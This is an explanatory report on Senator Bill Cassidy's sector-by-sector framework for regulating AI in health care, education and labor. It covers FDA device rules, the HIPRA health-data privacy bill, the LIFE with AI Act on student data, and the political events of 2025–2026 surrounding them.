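# Senator Bill Cassidy's framework for AI in health, education and labor

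## Who is Bill Cassidy, and why does he want AI regulated by sector?

Bill Cassidy is a physician and Republican senator from Louisiana who chairs the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (HELP). In September 2023 he published a white paper, *Exploring Congress' Framework for the Future of AI*, in which he argued for sector-specific regulation rather than one law for AI. He wanted the regulators who already oversee medicine, schools and workplaces to handle AI in their own fields, and Congress to step in where their powers fall short. The alternative, broad regulation, would put all uses of AI under a single law or agency.

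Before entering politics, Cassidy treated liver disease in a Louisiana public hospital. He entered the House of Representatives in 2009 and the Senate in 2015, became the ranking member of the HELP Committee (the senior member of the minority party) in 2023, and took the chair in January 2025. Roll Call's *Cassidy's defeat complicates Senate Health committee's future* reports that his colleagues know him as an institutionalist and a health policy specialist. Its account of his chairmanship mostly covers vaccines, abortion, health savings accounts and his quarrels with the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., and doesn't mention AI. He worked on AI as a sideline for three years.

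### What HELP controls

The HELP Committee writes legislation on health, education and labor. It oversees the federal departments responsible for those areas, along with agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews drugs and medical devices, including some software. The committee votes on nominees for the main health posts before the full Senate does, and it can stall them. When Cassidy lost his primary in May 2026, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been without a permanent head for more than eight months, which Roll Call blamed partly on his difficulties with President Trump's nominees.

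Much of health and technology policy falls outside the committee's jurisdiction. When Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent who is HELP's ranking member, introduced his bill for universal public health insurance in April 2026, it went to the Finance Committee, Campbell (2026) reported in *Sanders*. Self-driving trucks, which Cassidy discusses in the white paper as a threat to jobs, came before the Commerce Committee. So when Cassidy argues for regulating AI by sector, he is also arguing for work that his own committee can do. This may help explain why the white paper covers three fields and leaves out others, such as banking, policing and elections, though it doesn't mean he is wrong.

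### The white paper

Cassidy released the document on 6 September 2023, according to AGD's *Senator Cassidy Releases White Paper and Request for Information On AI* (2023), a notice to dentists. With it he issued a request for information, a public call for comments that a legislator uses to prepare a bill. A week later Chuck Schumer, then the Senate's majority leader, opened a series of closed forums at which technology executives, researchers and advocates advised senators on all kinds of AI legislation. Cassidy does not name Schumer, but he opens by warning a Senate that "begins to consider legislation" against a sweeping approach, and he seems to have timed the release to make the case for narrower rules before the forums began.

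He issued a second request in the same week, on the privacy of health data. Organizations had until late September to answer both. The law-firm note *Senate HELP Committee Ranking Member Requests Stakeholder Feedback on AI* (2023) pointed out that this was a short window. The deadline for the white paper was 22 September, sixteen days after its release.

The U.S. Senate later printed the full text in the record of a November 2023 hearing on AI in health care. A short introduction contains nearly all of the general argument, and is followed by long surveys of medicine, education and work, then a list of questions. Cassidy defines AI as "computers, or computer-powered machines, exhibiting human-like intelligent capabilities", a working definition he put together from two Oxford dictionary entries and a sentence by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. It is loose enough to cover both a heart-rhythm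 sensor in a watch and a chatbot that writes essays. That would be a serious defect in a broad statute, where the definition would decide who had to obey. It is acceptable under Cassidy's approach because the FDA regulates medical devices whether or not the software inside them counts as AI.

The framework closes with 79 questions, several of which combine two questions: 16 on health care, 33 on education and 30 on labor. Two of the education questions are about the workplace. In some, Cassidy asks for facts, such as how fast AI is displacing jobs. In others, he leaves the central policy choice to readers, such as who should be liable for an unsafe algorithm, whether Congress should act on job losses at all, and whether existing discrimination law is enough.

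In the white paper, Cassidy takes a position on where AI rules should come from and asks for help working out what they should be, but he does not set out a regulatory scheme. His wording is often tentative. He writes that Congress "may need to consider" targeted updates on medical devices, and that it needs to consider whether changes are needed for health data outside HIPAA, the 1996 privacy law that binds providers, insurers, clearinghouses and their contractors. His firmer recommendations mostly concern the FDA, which he wants Congress to support with expert staff.

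Several organizations responded to Cassidy's white paper. SIIA (2023), the trade association of the software and digital information industries, with more than 450 member companies, wrote on the day of the deadline to thank Cassidy for his leadership and offer to work with his staff. The National Health Law Program and the Association of American Universities also sent comments. The policy research firm Mathematica went further than the white paper, asking for risk management during a system's development, audits once it is in use, and rigorous evaluation of whether it works. It also urged investment in alignment research, a subject none of Cassidy's 79 questions had covered. Alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and Mathematica recommended it with future artificial general intelligence in mind.

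### The argument

Laid out in order, the case in the introduction runs as follows.

1. AI is an umbrella term for many techniques, and the risks it creates depend on how people use it.
2. The government already treats ordinary software this way. Cassidy writes that "there is no Federal department of software, nor should there be": regulators deal with software where it runs, in power plants, airplanes or X-ray machines.
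3. Congress should therefore adapt the rules it has, and look to new ones only where the existing rules cannot cope with AI as it changes.
4. Regulating too broadly is itself a risk. All-encompassing rules could entrench the companies that lead today and limit the problems that later innovators get to solve.

The X-ray machine is the strongest example for regulating AI by sector. Its software has to give the right dose and produce a readable image, and the people who can judge that know radiology and have the power to keep the machine off the market. A general AI agency would have to acquire the same knowledge, and then do so again for aircraft and power plants. The example also explains why Cassidy does not see his position as deregulation, since X-ray machines are heavily regulated.

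Cassidy's rule about when to write new law is ambiguous. He says that "we must adapt our current frameworks", and in the next sentence that Congress should create new ones or modernize existing ones only if the current ones are unable to accommodate AI. Adapting a framework and modernizing it sound like the same thing. The most charitable reading is probably that agencies should first use guidance and pilot programs to apply existing law to AI, and that Congress should amend the law only if that fails. But he doesn't explain how to judge whether it has failed. By his own account, the FDA's device rules were not designed for products that keep changing after approval, and little federal law covers the surveillance of workers. Someone who wanted extensive new legislation could accept his rule and argue that current frameworks are already unable to accommodate AI.

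Cassidy cites a commentary by Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, for the claim that a one-size-fits-all law would stifle innovation. He cites Thierer again to question forecasts of job losses. Only part of the definition comes from Andreessen, but his firm invests in AI companies, and the essay cited is a polemic titled, judging by its web address, "AI will save the world". Most of the document's 116 notes cite agencies, journals, consultancies and the press. However, the few that cite Thierer and Andreessen support the general argument, where the evidence is thinnest and the warning about entrenched incumbents has no note.

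Cassidy's warning that broad regulation would favor incumbents also applies to sector rules. The usual reasoning, which is plausible, is that compliance has fixed costs, and a large company can spread them over more sales than a small one can. Sector rules have fixed costs too. Getting a device through FDA review is expensive, and a start-up selling one product to hospitals, schools and employers would have to learn three sets of rules where a broad law might give it one. Which approach favors incumbents more will depend on how demanding the rules are and whether small firms get exemptions. Cassidy doesn't compare the two, so his warning is more a caution about drafting than a reason to regulate by sector.

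As chair, Cassidy still wanted AI regulated by sector. In 2025 he repeated that one size would not fit all, and added, "But something is needed." In 2023 he had put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted new law, but by 2025 he assumed some was needed.

### Where the sectors leave gaps

Suppose a hospital, a school district and a recruiter all license the same language model, which has a flaw that makes it process some people's records less accurately than others'. The FDA may see the problem if the hospital's tool counts as a device, the Department of Education if student records are involved, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission if a rejected applicant complains. Each agency would be examining a customer of the company that trained the model, and none has clear authority over the company itself. Cassidy calls AI a "general-purpose technology" in his introduction, and that generality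 weakens the comparison with X-ray software. In his questions on education, he asks how foundational models "not designed with children or the classroom in mind" come into play, but he doesn't offer an answer.

Defenders of sector-specific regulation can reasonably reply that a model's safety depends on where it is used. An error rate that is harmless in a lesson plan could kill someone in a sepsis ward, and on this view only a regulator who knows the ward can set the limit. Common standards can then take the place of a common regulator. Cassidy asks about the proper role of the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology that is not tied to any one industry. This reply answers a large part of the objection, but a voluntary standard binds only those who adopt it, and regulators in health, education and labor would each still have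 to find the same flaw in a shared model.

Privacy is a harder case for Cassidy's sector-by-sector approach. HIPAA protects health data according to who holds it, so the same heart-rate reading is protected in a clinic's files but may not be in a fitness app. Cassidy concedes in the white paper that AI can also re-identify records stripped of names. The harm arises as data move between settings, so rules that each cover only one setting will tend to miss it. He eventually responded with a separate bill, the Health Information Privacy Reform Act (HIPRA), to cover health data that HIPAA doesn't. This could be the framework working as intended, with Congress finding a gap and filling it, or a sign that gaps will keep appearing and each will need its own bill.

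Cassidy's view is more accurately described as regulation by use, and "sector" is a slightly misleading word for it. Several of the laws he wants to rely on already cross industries, and each covers a particular kind of conduct. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, for example, bans employment discrimination by race, color, religion, national origin or sex in steelworks and hospitals alike, and it does not mention technology.

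Cassidy is candid about the existing regulators' weaknesses. He writes of the FDA's "perennial challenges recruiting and retaining qualified staff" and says that the agency "is still figuring out" how to assess devices that use AI. With employee monitoring, the problem is more a lack of law than a lack of staff, since courts generally allow it where the employer has a valid business purpose. On staffing, he would presumably reply that a new department would have to compete for the same scarce engineers and would start without any doctors. That seems right, but his approach still depends on how well the agencies are working in a given year, and 2026 was a poor year for the FDA. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, resigned in the spring, and *Democrats target RFK Jr. when they take control of Senate* (Skinner, 2026) reported that the agency was getting an acting commissioner, Sara Brenner, at the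 start of December.

Cassidy does not discuss catastrophic risks, such as AI helping someone make a biological weapon or people losing control of advanced systems. He comes closest in a passing phrase about "mission-critical risks". Loss of control could be left to another committee, but omitting biological risk is harder to excuse because preparing for epidemics is part of HELP's work. At the November 2023 hearing whose record contains the white paper, Dr. Inglesby, a witness, asked senators to focus on "the very high end risks around AI and the biological sciences" as well as on privacy and bias.

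The omission affects the argument's logic as well as its coverage. If a system is dangerous because of what it can do, no matter who uses it, then the risk doesn't depend on the use, and a regulator who waits until the system is used in a hospital may act too late.

### The opposite bill

Sanders starts from roughly that point. In September 2026 he introduced a bill to create a Department of AI and to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human abilities. The bill is almost the opposite of the white paper, in which Cassidy took it as obvious that nobody should want a federal department of software. A Department of AI would be very close to that. The ban also restricts what a system is capable of, so it applies before anyone has put the system to use, and no sector regulator could enforce it.

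The two positions are more compatible than they look. A government could bar the development of certain systems and still let the FDA decide which diagnostic tools are good enough to sell, and Cassidy's case against a general agency is most convincing for everyday tools like these. The two men disagree about whether anything about AI as such needs a regulator. Cassidy assumes in his introduction that nothing does, and the comparison with software cannot settle the matter because the dispute is about whether advanced AI is relevantly like earlier software.

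### State laws and the moratorium vote

Cassidy's argument against one broad federal law leaves open what the states may do. Sector rules can exist with or without federal preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. Federal law on medical devices already displaces some state requirements, while Title VII largely leaves states free to protect workers further. In the white paper, Cassidy mentions the AI laws of Maryland, Illinois and New York City without criticizing them, asks what role states should have in schools and workplaces, and does not propose preemption.

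Cassidy had to vote on AI regulation in 2025. The Republican budget bill of that summer contained a provision that the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* describes as a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. The Senate's milder version would only have kept states that regulate AI from drawing on a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, offered an amendment to strike the provision.

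The Senate adopted it by 99 votes to 1 at 4:24 a.m. on 1 July 2025. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against it, according to the Senate Press Gallery's log (2025). Bill Sponsor's *Senate Amendment 2814 to Senate Amendment 2360* (2025) lists the same tally as record vote 363. All 100 senators voted, so Cassidy must have been among the 99 in favor.

Cassidy's vote to strike the moratorium is weak evidence of his views on preemption, because the vote count implies that Ted Cruz of Texas, who had championed the moratorium in the Senate, also voted to strike it. Cassidy did not hold out for the moratorium when it came to the floor, but he might still support preemption in a narrower law, such as one on medical devices.

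### His departure

Cassidy's term ends in January 2027, so he will not be in the Senate to press the case after that. He voted to convict Donald Trump in the 2021 impeachment trial, and Trump later endorsed a challenger, Representative Julia Letlow. In the Republican primary on 16 May 2026, Cassidy came third with 24.8 percent, behind Letlow with 44.8 percent and the state treasurer, John Fleming, with 28.3 percent. Letlow won the runoff in June, then won the general election on 3 November by about two points.

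The Congress ends at the same time, and any bill that has not become law lapses with it, including HIPRA and the LIFE with AI Act, his bill on student data and AI in schools. Committee approval does not prevent this. HELP backed data privacy legislation on wearable health technology on 30 July 2026, according to Roll Call's *CDC, public health preparedness nominees advance in Senate* (2026), but a measure at that stage still needs to pass both chambers. Someone else would have to reintroduce the bills in the new Congress.

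Bernie Sanders, whose plan for AI is the opposite of Cassidy's, will probably chair the committee next. Robinson (2026) reported in *Vermont's Sen. Bernie Sanders poised to get back powerful committee chair* that, after Democrats won both chambers in November, Sanders said he intended to take back the HELP chair, which he had held two years earlier. Rand Paul of Kentucky plans to serve as the senior Republican, and Democrats will have a majority of 56 to 44. Sanders told reporters that his priority for the committee would be Medicare for All, according to Campbell. As chair, he could not create a Department of AI by himself, because another committee, Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, ordinarily handles the organization of the executive branch.

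## What does he propose for AI in medicine and for health data?

Cassidy's approach is easiest to try in medicine because the FDA already reviews drugs and many devices before companies may sell them. In his white paper, he calls the agency's framework for drug research "generally well-suited" to AI, but writes that its framework for medical devices "was not designed for devices that incorporate evolving AI".

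The difference makes sense because a company that uses AI to pick a molecule still has to test it in the laboratory and in clinical trials, where a bad pick should fail. Companies sent the FDA more than 100 drug applications with AI components in 2021. Cassidy wants Congress to encourage the use of AI in drug development, and he wants the agency to use AI in its own reviews. His reasoning is weaker when a company uses AI to produce the evidence itself, for instance by analyzing trial results, because the trial may then not expose the AI's errors. The FDA issued draft guidance on that use in January 2025, asking companies to show that a model is credible for the specific question it helps to answer.

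### Devices that keep changing

One of Cassidy's examples of an AI device is the Apple Watch feature that looks for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke. The watch shines light into the wrist to time the pulse, and an algorithm alerts the wearer if the rhythm looks irregular. The FDA authorized the alert in 2018.

Cassidy's first complaint about the device rules is that scrutiny depends on whether a product legally counts as a device. The FDA reviews a watch's heart rhythm alert, for example, but not its step counter. In 2016 Congress excluded software that encourages a healthy lifestyle from the legal definition of a device. It also excluded some clinical decision support, which is software that suggests a diagnosis, risk or treatment to a clinician, as long as the clinician can check the basis for the suggestion. The rhythm alert fits neither exclusion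 because it interprets a signal from the body and addresses the wearer directly. The FDA has authority over some other products but chooses not to use it, a policy known as enforcement discretion.

The agency has since used that discretion more. In January 2026 it revised its guidance on wellness products and decision support, mostly in developers' favor. It no longer intends to enforce device requirements against software that gives a clinician a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the clinician can review the reasoning. That may well be sensible for low-risk tools, but it doesn't fix the uneven scrutiny that Cassidy described.

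His second complaint is that the FDA reviews one version of a product, while a developer may want to retrain an algorithm every few months. The agency tried to address this with a pilot program that would have certified software developers instead of their products. Cassidy writes that such efforts "have presented more questions" about how the FDA will treat these devices, and that the agency acknowledges Congress may need to update the law.

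Congress had already made one such update in December 2022, when it authorized what the FDA calls predetermined change control plans. If the watch's maker retrains its algorithm every year on new recordings, it would ordinarily need a new submission for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. With a change plan, the company describes the expected changes in its original application, explains how it will test each new version and what results that version must reach, and assesses the risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can release the versions it covers without another review. The plan could cover retraining the alert on more wearers, but the company would have to apply again to turn the alert into a detector of heart failure.

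This is probably the clearest example of what Cassidy means by a targeted update, because the FDA keeps its role and Congress changes one rule that didn't suit the technology. The FDA issued final guidance on the plans in December 2024. They only work for changes that a developer can foresee, so they suit a rhythm detector much better than a chatbot that patients can ask about anything.

### Transparency, effectiveness and liability

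Cassidy sets three conditions for a good framework. Developers should be open about how they designed a product and what it is for, there should be a clear way to measure whether it works, and everyone involved should know who is liable when it fails.

For the watch, transparency would include telling wearers that the alert is not meant for people who already know they have atrial fibrillation. Effectiveness is harder to measure. Cassidy notes that an algorithm may not suit populations unlike the one it was trained on, and a sensor that reads light through the skin has to work on every skin tone. A single accuracy figure for all wearers could hide poor results in one group.

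He lists the parties who might be liable ("the original developer, most recent developer, clinician, or other party") but doesn't choose among them. If the watch misses an irregular rhythm and the wearer has a stroke, the fault might lie with the original algorithm, last month's retraining, or a doctor who relied on the lack of an alert. State courts decide most such cases. Federal law blocks many state claims over devices that have passed the FDA's strictest form of review, but most AI devices reach the market through less strict routes. He proposes neither a new federal liability rule nor waiting for the courts to develop one, though the "predictable framework" he asks for would require one or the other.

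### The sepsis figure

Cassidy's main warning about relying on algorithms concerns a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. He writes that the model "only accurately predicted the occurrence of sepsis 7 percent of the time". He cites a commentary on the research, not the study itself, and misinterprets the figure.

Andrew Wong and colleagues published the study, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, in JAMA Internal Medicine in 2021. They compared the scores of a model sold by Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, with what happened in 38,455 past hospitalizations at the University of Michigan's medical center. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of these, or about 7 percent. At the threshold the researchers used, the model would have raised an alert in 6,971 hospitalizations,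 including 843 in which the patient developed sepsis. It therefore caught a third of the sepsis cases, and about one in eight alerts was correct.

The mistake may come from another 7 percent figure in the study. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model identified 183, or 7 percent, who had not received antibiotics in time. Those were the patients for whom an alert might have given clinicians new information.

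The true figures are still poor, and they support Cassidy's point that clinicians can rely too heavily on such tools. They come from one medical center, and a different threshold would have meant fewer missed cases but more false alarms, or the reverse. But his version confuses how often the model is right with how much it adds to what clinicians already know, and a regulator would need to know both. For example, a watch that correctly flags irregular heartbeats helps little if the wearer's doctor has already found them.

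Cassidy says the FDA responded in September 2022 by proposing guidance that would bring such algorithms under device review. The guidance was final by then, and the agency had issued drafts in 2017 and 2019, before the study appeared. The findings may have influenced the final version, but they can't have started the process.

### Algorithms that deny care

Cassidy is enthusiastic about AI in health administration, which he says takes up 15 to 30 percent of health spending. But he worries that insurers will use it to refuse needed care. He cites a ProPublica investigation of Cigna, where an algorithm helped the company reject claims in batches of thousands with a single click, and Stat's reporting on an algorithm UnitedHealth used for Medicare patients. Ms. Huberty, a witness at the November 2023 hearing, told senators about harm to patients when "the doctors cannot override the AI".

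The FDA is little help here, because an algorithm that decides what an insurer will pay for doesn't diagnose or treat anyone. Cassidy says that Congress must prevent such denials but doesn't name a regulator to do it, which is awkward because he argues for relying on existing ones. One candidate is the federal agency that runs Medicare. In February 2024 it told the private plans it pays that they may use algorithms to assist with coverage decisions, but must base each decision on the patient's own circumstances. This is roughly the sector-specific regulation Cassidy has in mind, but it doesn't apply to the insurance that most working-age people have.

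### The gap in HIPAA

The FDA's review of the watch covers whether the alert works well enough to sell, but not who may buy the wearer's heart readings. Digital Health Insights' *What's next for the Senate bill that puts wearable health data* (2026) explains that HIPAA doesn't cover readings in a consumer smartwatch account, so the wearer depends mainly on the manufacturer's privacy policy and the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) general power to punish deceptive practices.

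In 2023 the FTC took action against GoodRx, a prescription discount company, for sharing users' prescription and health information with Facebook and Google after promising not to. Gary Hsuanyu Liu, a scholar of health data law, cites the case in the Petrie-Flom Center's *A New Bill Would Extend Health Privacy Law to Your Phone*. GoodRx paid a $1.5 million penalty under the Health Breach Notification Rule, which requires companies outside HIPAA that hold personal health records to tell users when someone has obtained their data without their permission. The rule applies whether or not a company has promised privacy, but it doesn't set general limits on what a company may collect or keep.

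Cassidy asked for advice on this gap in his second request for information of September 2023. In the resulting report, *Strengthening Health Data Privacy for Americans*, published in February 2024, he favored updating HIPAA over replacing it and called for safeguards on data the law does not cover. He introduced HIPRA on 4 November 2025. On 30 July 2026, the HELP Committee adopted his rewritten version of the bill by voice vote and approved it 22 to 0, Roll Call reported.

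### What HIPRA would require

HIPRA would apply to organizations that hold identifiable health information but fall outside HIPAA. These include makers of wearables, app developers, data brokers and cash-only clinics, as well as the contractors that process data for them. The bill defines health information as anything that identifies or could identify a person and relates to that person's health, care or payment for care. The committee added precise location data that could indicate an attempt to get care, so a watch that recorded its wearer's location inside a cardiology clinic would hold protected information even if it took no medical readings.

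According to *HIPRA Advances Out of Senate HELP Committee* (2026), an advisory from the law firm Alston & Bird, the rewritten bill would bar companies from collecting or keeping more health data than is reasonably necessary, with exceptions for purposes such as fraud prevention and supervised research. Companies would need a user's written permission to sell, license or transfer the data or use it for marketing, and the user could withdraw that permission. Users could see, correct and move their data, and companies would have to delete it within 30 days of a request. Companies also could not give the data to any government body without a warrant, subpoena or similar order.

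If the watch's owner shows an irregular rhythm to her cardiologist, who copies it into her chart, HIPAA would govern the copy in the chart and HIPRA the one in her watch account. When data go from the hospital to an app she has chosen, the hospital could require the app to accept her terms of use in writing, but it could not use that requirement as an excuse to refuse the transfer.

The committee also removed some protections. As introduced, the U.S. Senate's *Health Information Privacy Reform Act* (HIPRA) would have made companies tell users in plain language, before a device began collecting wellness data, that HIPAA would not protect the data, and offer them a way to opt out. It placed a similar duty on apps that obtain hospital records at a patient's request. The committee dropped both duties, which would have applied without waiting for a regulator, although Budhraja (2026), in *The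 Senate Rewrote HIPRA*, a post for a health-data company, says only the first would have. The loss is smaller than it may seem, because a warning that HIPAA doesn't apply could confuse people once another federal law does. The amended bill would also still give users a right to a privacy notice, but they would have to wait for regulations to get it.

### De-identified data and AI

Companies often sell or share health data after removing names, and Cassidy warned in 2023 that AI can help identify the people in such data again. Under HIPAA, an organization can de-identify a record by removing 18 kinds of identifier or by having an expert determine that the risk of anyone recognizing the person is very small. HIPRA would require at least the expert's judgment, and it would ban re-identification, with civil penalties. The stricter standard seems right for data from a watch, because a year of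 heart readings and sleep times could form a pattern unique to one person, and deleting the listed identifiers may not remove it.

The committee strengthened the AI provision more than any other. Under HIPAA's "minimum necessary" standard, organizations should use or disclose no more health information than a task requires. This is hard to apply to AI because developers usually want as much data as they can get and can't always tell in advance which data will be useful. The original bill would have required the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to publish guidance on applying the standard to AI. The amended text, as Budhraja quotes it, calls for binding regulations within a year of enactment, covering information used to "train, develop, validate, modify, or operate" a model. HHS would write them with the FDA and the government's health-technology office, and review them at least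 every three years.

The word "operate" extends the rule beyond training data to the data a model uses each time it runs. The provision also covers data that HIPAA already protects, so it would affect hospitals as well as app makers. Liu overlooks this when he writes for the Petrie-Flom Center that the bill would change nothing "on the hospital side".

For the watch, the rule would be in tension with the FDA's change plans. Retraining the alert every year requires a steady supply of recordings, and checking that it works for every group of wearers also requires demographic data. If HHS reads "necessary" narrowly, it could make the algorithm worse or its failures harder to find, but a loose reading would leave the limit with little effect. The bill leaves that choice to the regulations, and its best safeguard is probably that the FDA would help write them.

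### Enforcement and state law

HHS and the FTC would share enforcement, using HIPAA's existing civil penalties. They would have 180 days to agree on who takes the lead and how to avoid fining a company twice for the same conduct. Individuals could not sue under the act.

HIPRA would adopt HIPAA's preemption rule, under which federal law overrides a conflicting state law unless the state law protects privacy more strictly. Washington State's My Health My Data Act, which lets people sue, would remain in force. A smartwatch owner in Washington could therefore sue the manufacturer over the sale of her heart data, while an owner in a state without such a law would have to rely on a federal agency to act. Companies would have to meet the new federal minimum and keep track of state laws.

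### Objections

Liu's main criticism is that HIPRA contains "almost no actual rules, only instructions". HHS would have 18 months after enactment to write the privacy and security standards, and he thinks it would write them cautiously because it would expect lawsuits. HHS lost such a case in June 2025, when a federal judge in Texas struck down nationwide its April 2024 rule giving extra protection to reproductive health information. Liu concedes that HIPRA would strengthen the department's legal position by granting it explicit authority. But he thinks a cautious agency would copy HIPAA and treat all health data alike, giving a fertility log the same protection as a step count. He would prefer rules that grow stricter as data reveal more.

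That is a serious objection to the bill, and to some extent to Cassidy's whole approach, which depends on agencies being willing and able to fill in the details. But writing all the details into the statute would also be a problem, because Congress rarely revises privacy laws. Detailed rules about smartwatches from 2026 could look as dated in twenty years as HIPAA does now.

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, was milder, saying that the amended bill "is not perfect" and offering to help improve it, according to Digital Health Insights. Alston & Bird expects resistance from digital health companies, app developers and advertising platforms, though no senator on the committee spoke against the bill.

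Digital Health Insights also doubted that HHS would meet an 18-month deadline, because in August 2026 HHS was five years late in finishing an update to HIPAA's privacy rule that it had proposed in 2021. *Updated HIPAA privacy law sets rules for sharing health data with apps* (Hughes, 2026) reported on 17 November that a new update to the rule will get patients their records faster and also covers sharing data with apps. This may make HIPRA more necessary, because HIPAA generally stops protecting records once they reach an app the patient chose.

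HIPRA was placed on the Senate's calendar on 4 August 2026, the last step listed in IFEBP's *Health Information Privacy Reform Act*, a tracking page kept by a foundation for employee benefit plans. At the end of that month it had one Democratic cosponsor, Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire, and no companion bill in the House. Cassidy's Health Care Cybersecurity and Resiliency Act, which would require health organizations to adopt minimum protections such as multifactor authentication, passed the Senate by unanimous consent around the start of October. The House had not acted on it when Greig (2026) reported the vote in *Senate passes healthcare cybersecurity bill after 190 million impacted*.

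## What does he propose for AI in schools and for student data?

Education has no equivalent of the FDA, so no federal agency checks whether an AI tutor teaches well before a school district buys it. Federal law also forbids the Department of Education to direct what schools teach. Because Cassidy prefers to rely on existing regulators, he has fewer options in education than in medicine. The strongest federal law he can use covers student privacy, and his education bill is also mostly about privacy, although most of what he wrote about schools in 2023 was about learning.

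### A shortcut or a sparring partner

The education section of Cassidy's white paper starts with tutoring for students who fell behind during the pandemic. He thinks AI could supplement human tutors, and his example is Khanmigo, a chatbot from the nonprofit Khan Academy that guides students to an answer by asking them questions. He also expects AI to help teachers grade work and plan lessons, leaving them more time for individual instruction. He calls security robots that patrol school grounds "a promising innovation", citing a single newspaper article.

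Cassidy cites Georgia State University as a famous success. Its graduation rate was once 32 percent, and the rate for students from low-income families was 10 percentage points lower than for other students. The university began using chatbots to send students personal messages and data analysis to identify those at risk of dropping out, so that advisers could step in early. Cassidy writes that the graduation rate has risen and that race, ethnicity and income no longer predict who succeeds.

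He doesn't give the new rate, and he relies on the university's own 2020 report, which uses 2003 as its low point. A comparison over that many years can't show how much the software contributed, because the university may also have changed its admissions, teaching or financial aid. The software also helps advisers decide whom to call, so the example is weak evidence of whether a chatbot can teach algebra.

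But Cassidy also worries that students will cheat, that AI will give them wrong answers that look right, and that they will never learn to think critically. He mentions a survey in which nearly half of teachers and administrators expected AI to make their jobs harder within three years. He also cites New York City's ban on ChatGPT on school devices and networks. His source is a January 2023 news article, published eight months before his paper, so readers can't tell from it whether the ban was still in force when he published.

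Cassidy's central question is whether AI will be "a shortcut for students' critical thinking or an incredible sparring partner". To make it a sparring partner, he suggests that students criticize an AI-written essay, or submit their own argument and ask for probing questions. Both ideas depend more on the teacher's assignment than on the software. Since a student could also use the same chatbot both ways, the question is important for teachers but very hard for Congress to settle.

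### What FERPA protects

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), passed in 1974, applies to schools and colleges that take federal education money. Parents can inspect their child's education records and ask for corrections, and the school generally needs their consent to disclose the records to outsiders. These rights pass to students when they turn 18 or enter college. Schools can release "directory information", which often includes names, addresses and photographs, unless a parent opts out.

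FERPA regulates schools, not software companies. A school may share records with a vendor without asking parents if the vendor does work that school staff would otherwise do and the school keeps direct control over how the vendor uses the records. This rule suits a company that stores grades better than it suits an AI tutor, because the tutor creates new information about a child in every session and the school may not know what the company keeps.

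It isn't clear that all of this information counts as an education record. FERPA covers material "directly related" to a student that the school, or someone acting for it, "maintains". In 2002 the Supreme Court associated "maintains" with filing cabinets and permanent databases, which is hard to apply to a log of a child's wrong answers. In the white paper, Cassidy asked how AI programs handle personal information "in accordance with FERPA", but he proposed no changes to the law.

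### The LIFE with AI Act

Cassidy proposed the *Learning Innovation and Family Empowerment with AI Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025), or LIFE with AI Act, on 28 October 2025. It would amend the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) to define an education record as "any data or materials" that contain information related to a student and are maintained by the school or by an entity working "for or in coordination with" it. Dropping the word "directly" before "related" and adding "in coordination with" would cover far more of the data that vendors hold. Because the bill keeps the word "maintained", though, data that a tutor uses briefly and discards might still fall outside the law. The bill also seems to contain a drafting mistake that a committee could easily fix. Read literally, it would delete FERPA's list of exceptions, such as a teacher's private notes, while still referring to that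 list.

Schools would have to meet several new conditions to keep their federal education money, starting a year after enactment:

- They would publish the privacy terms of any educational technology contract involving student records for at least two weeks before signing it.
- They would require the vendor to certify that it will protect student data and obey privacy law, and to accept that the Secretary of Education may investigate it and put it on a public list of violators.
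- They would prohibit the use of student photographs to train facial recognition systems without a parent's consent. They also couldn't hire a yearbook company that sells the data it collects, or one that uses facial recognition without telling parents and getting their consent.
- If they release directory information, they would offer an opt-out form that works on a phone all year and takes the average adult no more than five minutes.

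Other parts of the bill are voluntary. States could award a "Golden Seal of Excellence in Student Data Privacy" to schools and districts that ask for parents' consent through an app or similar system. Vendors could join a safe harbor program, in which an independent organization certifies and monitors them. Vendors in good standing would be presumed to comply with federal student privacy law, though the Secretary could still take action against them. The bill doesn't specify who would pay the certifying organization. If vendors paid, the organization would have a reason to be lenient.

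The bill does less about learning. The Education Department would write guides for training teachers on AI, and districts could use an existing training grant for that purpose. In one research program for small businesses, the department would favor AI projects that seek to avoid weakening students' critical thinking and also meet two of four other criteria, such as adapting to individual students or serving those with special needs. This preference is the bill's most direct answer to Cassidy's question about shortcuts, but it only affects which products get research money, so a district could still buy an AI tutor that does students' homework for them.

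### Buying an AI tutor

Suppose a district wants an AI tutor for its fourth graders after all of these rules have taken effect.

1. The district negotiates a contract and publishes the privacy terms for two weeks. Parents can read them and complain, but the district doesn't have to change anything. The company can keep its trade secrets private, and the rule doesn't cover the price or any evidence that the tutor works.
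2. The company signs the certification and agrees to possible investigation. To save on legal work, the district can use a model privacy agreement from the Education Department.
3. If the district wants the seal, it tells each family what the tutor is for, what data it collects and what their child can do instead. If most parents refuse, the district needs a process for meeting with them. A district that doesn't care about the seal can skip this step.
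4. The children start using the tutor. The company keeps their transcripts and scores for the school, so these are education records and parents can ask to see them.
5. The district learns that the company has sold transcripts to an advertiser and reports it. If the Secretary finds a violation, the company goes on the public list for five years, or until the Secretary determines that it has fixed the problem. It can appeal, and the Secretary must decide within six months.

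Parents in this example gain a good deal of information but little power to refuse. LegisLetter's *S. 3063*, a bill tracker's summary, describes a new power for parents to "block" how companies use their children's data. The bill gives parents that power over facial recognition but not over the tutor, because it keeps the exception that lets schools share records with vendors.

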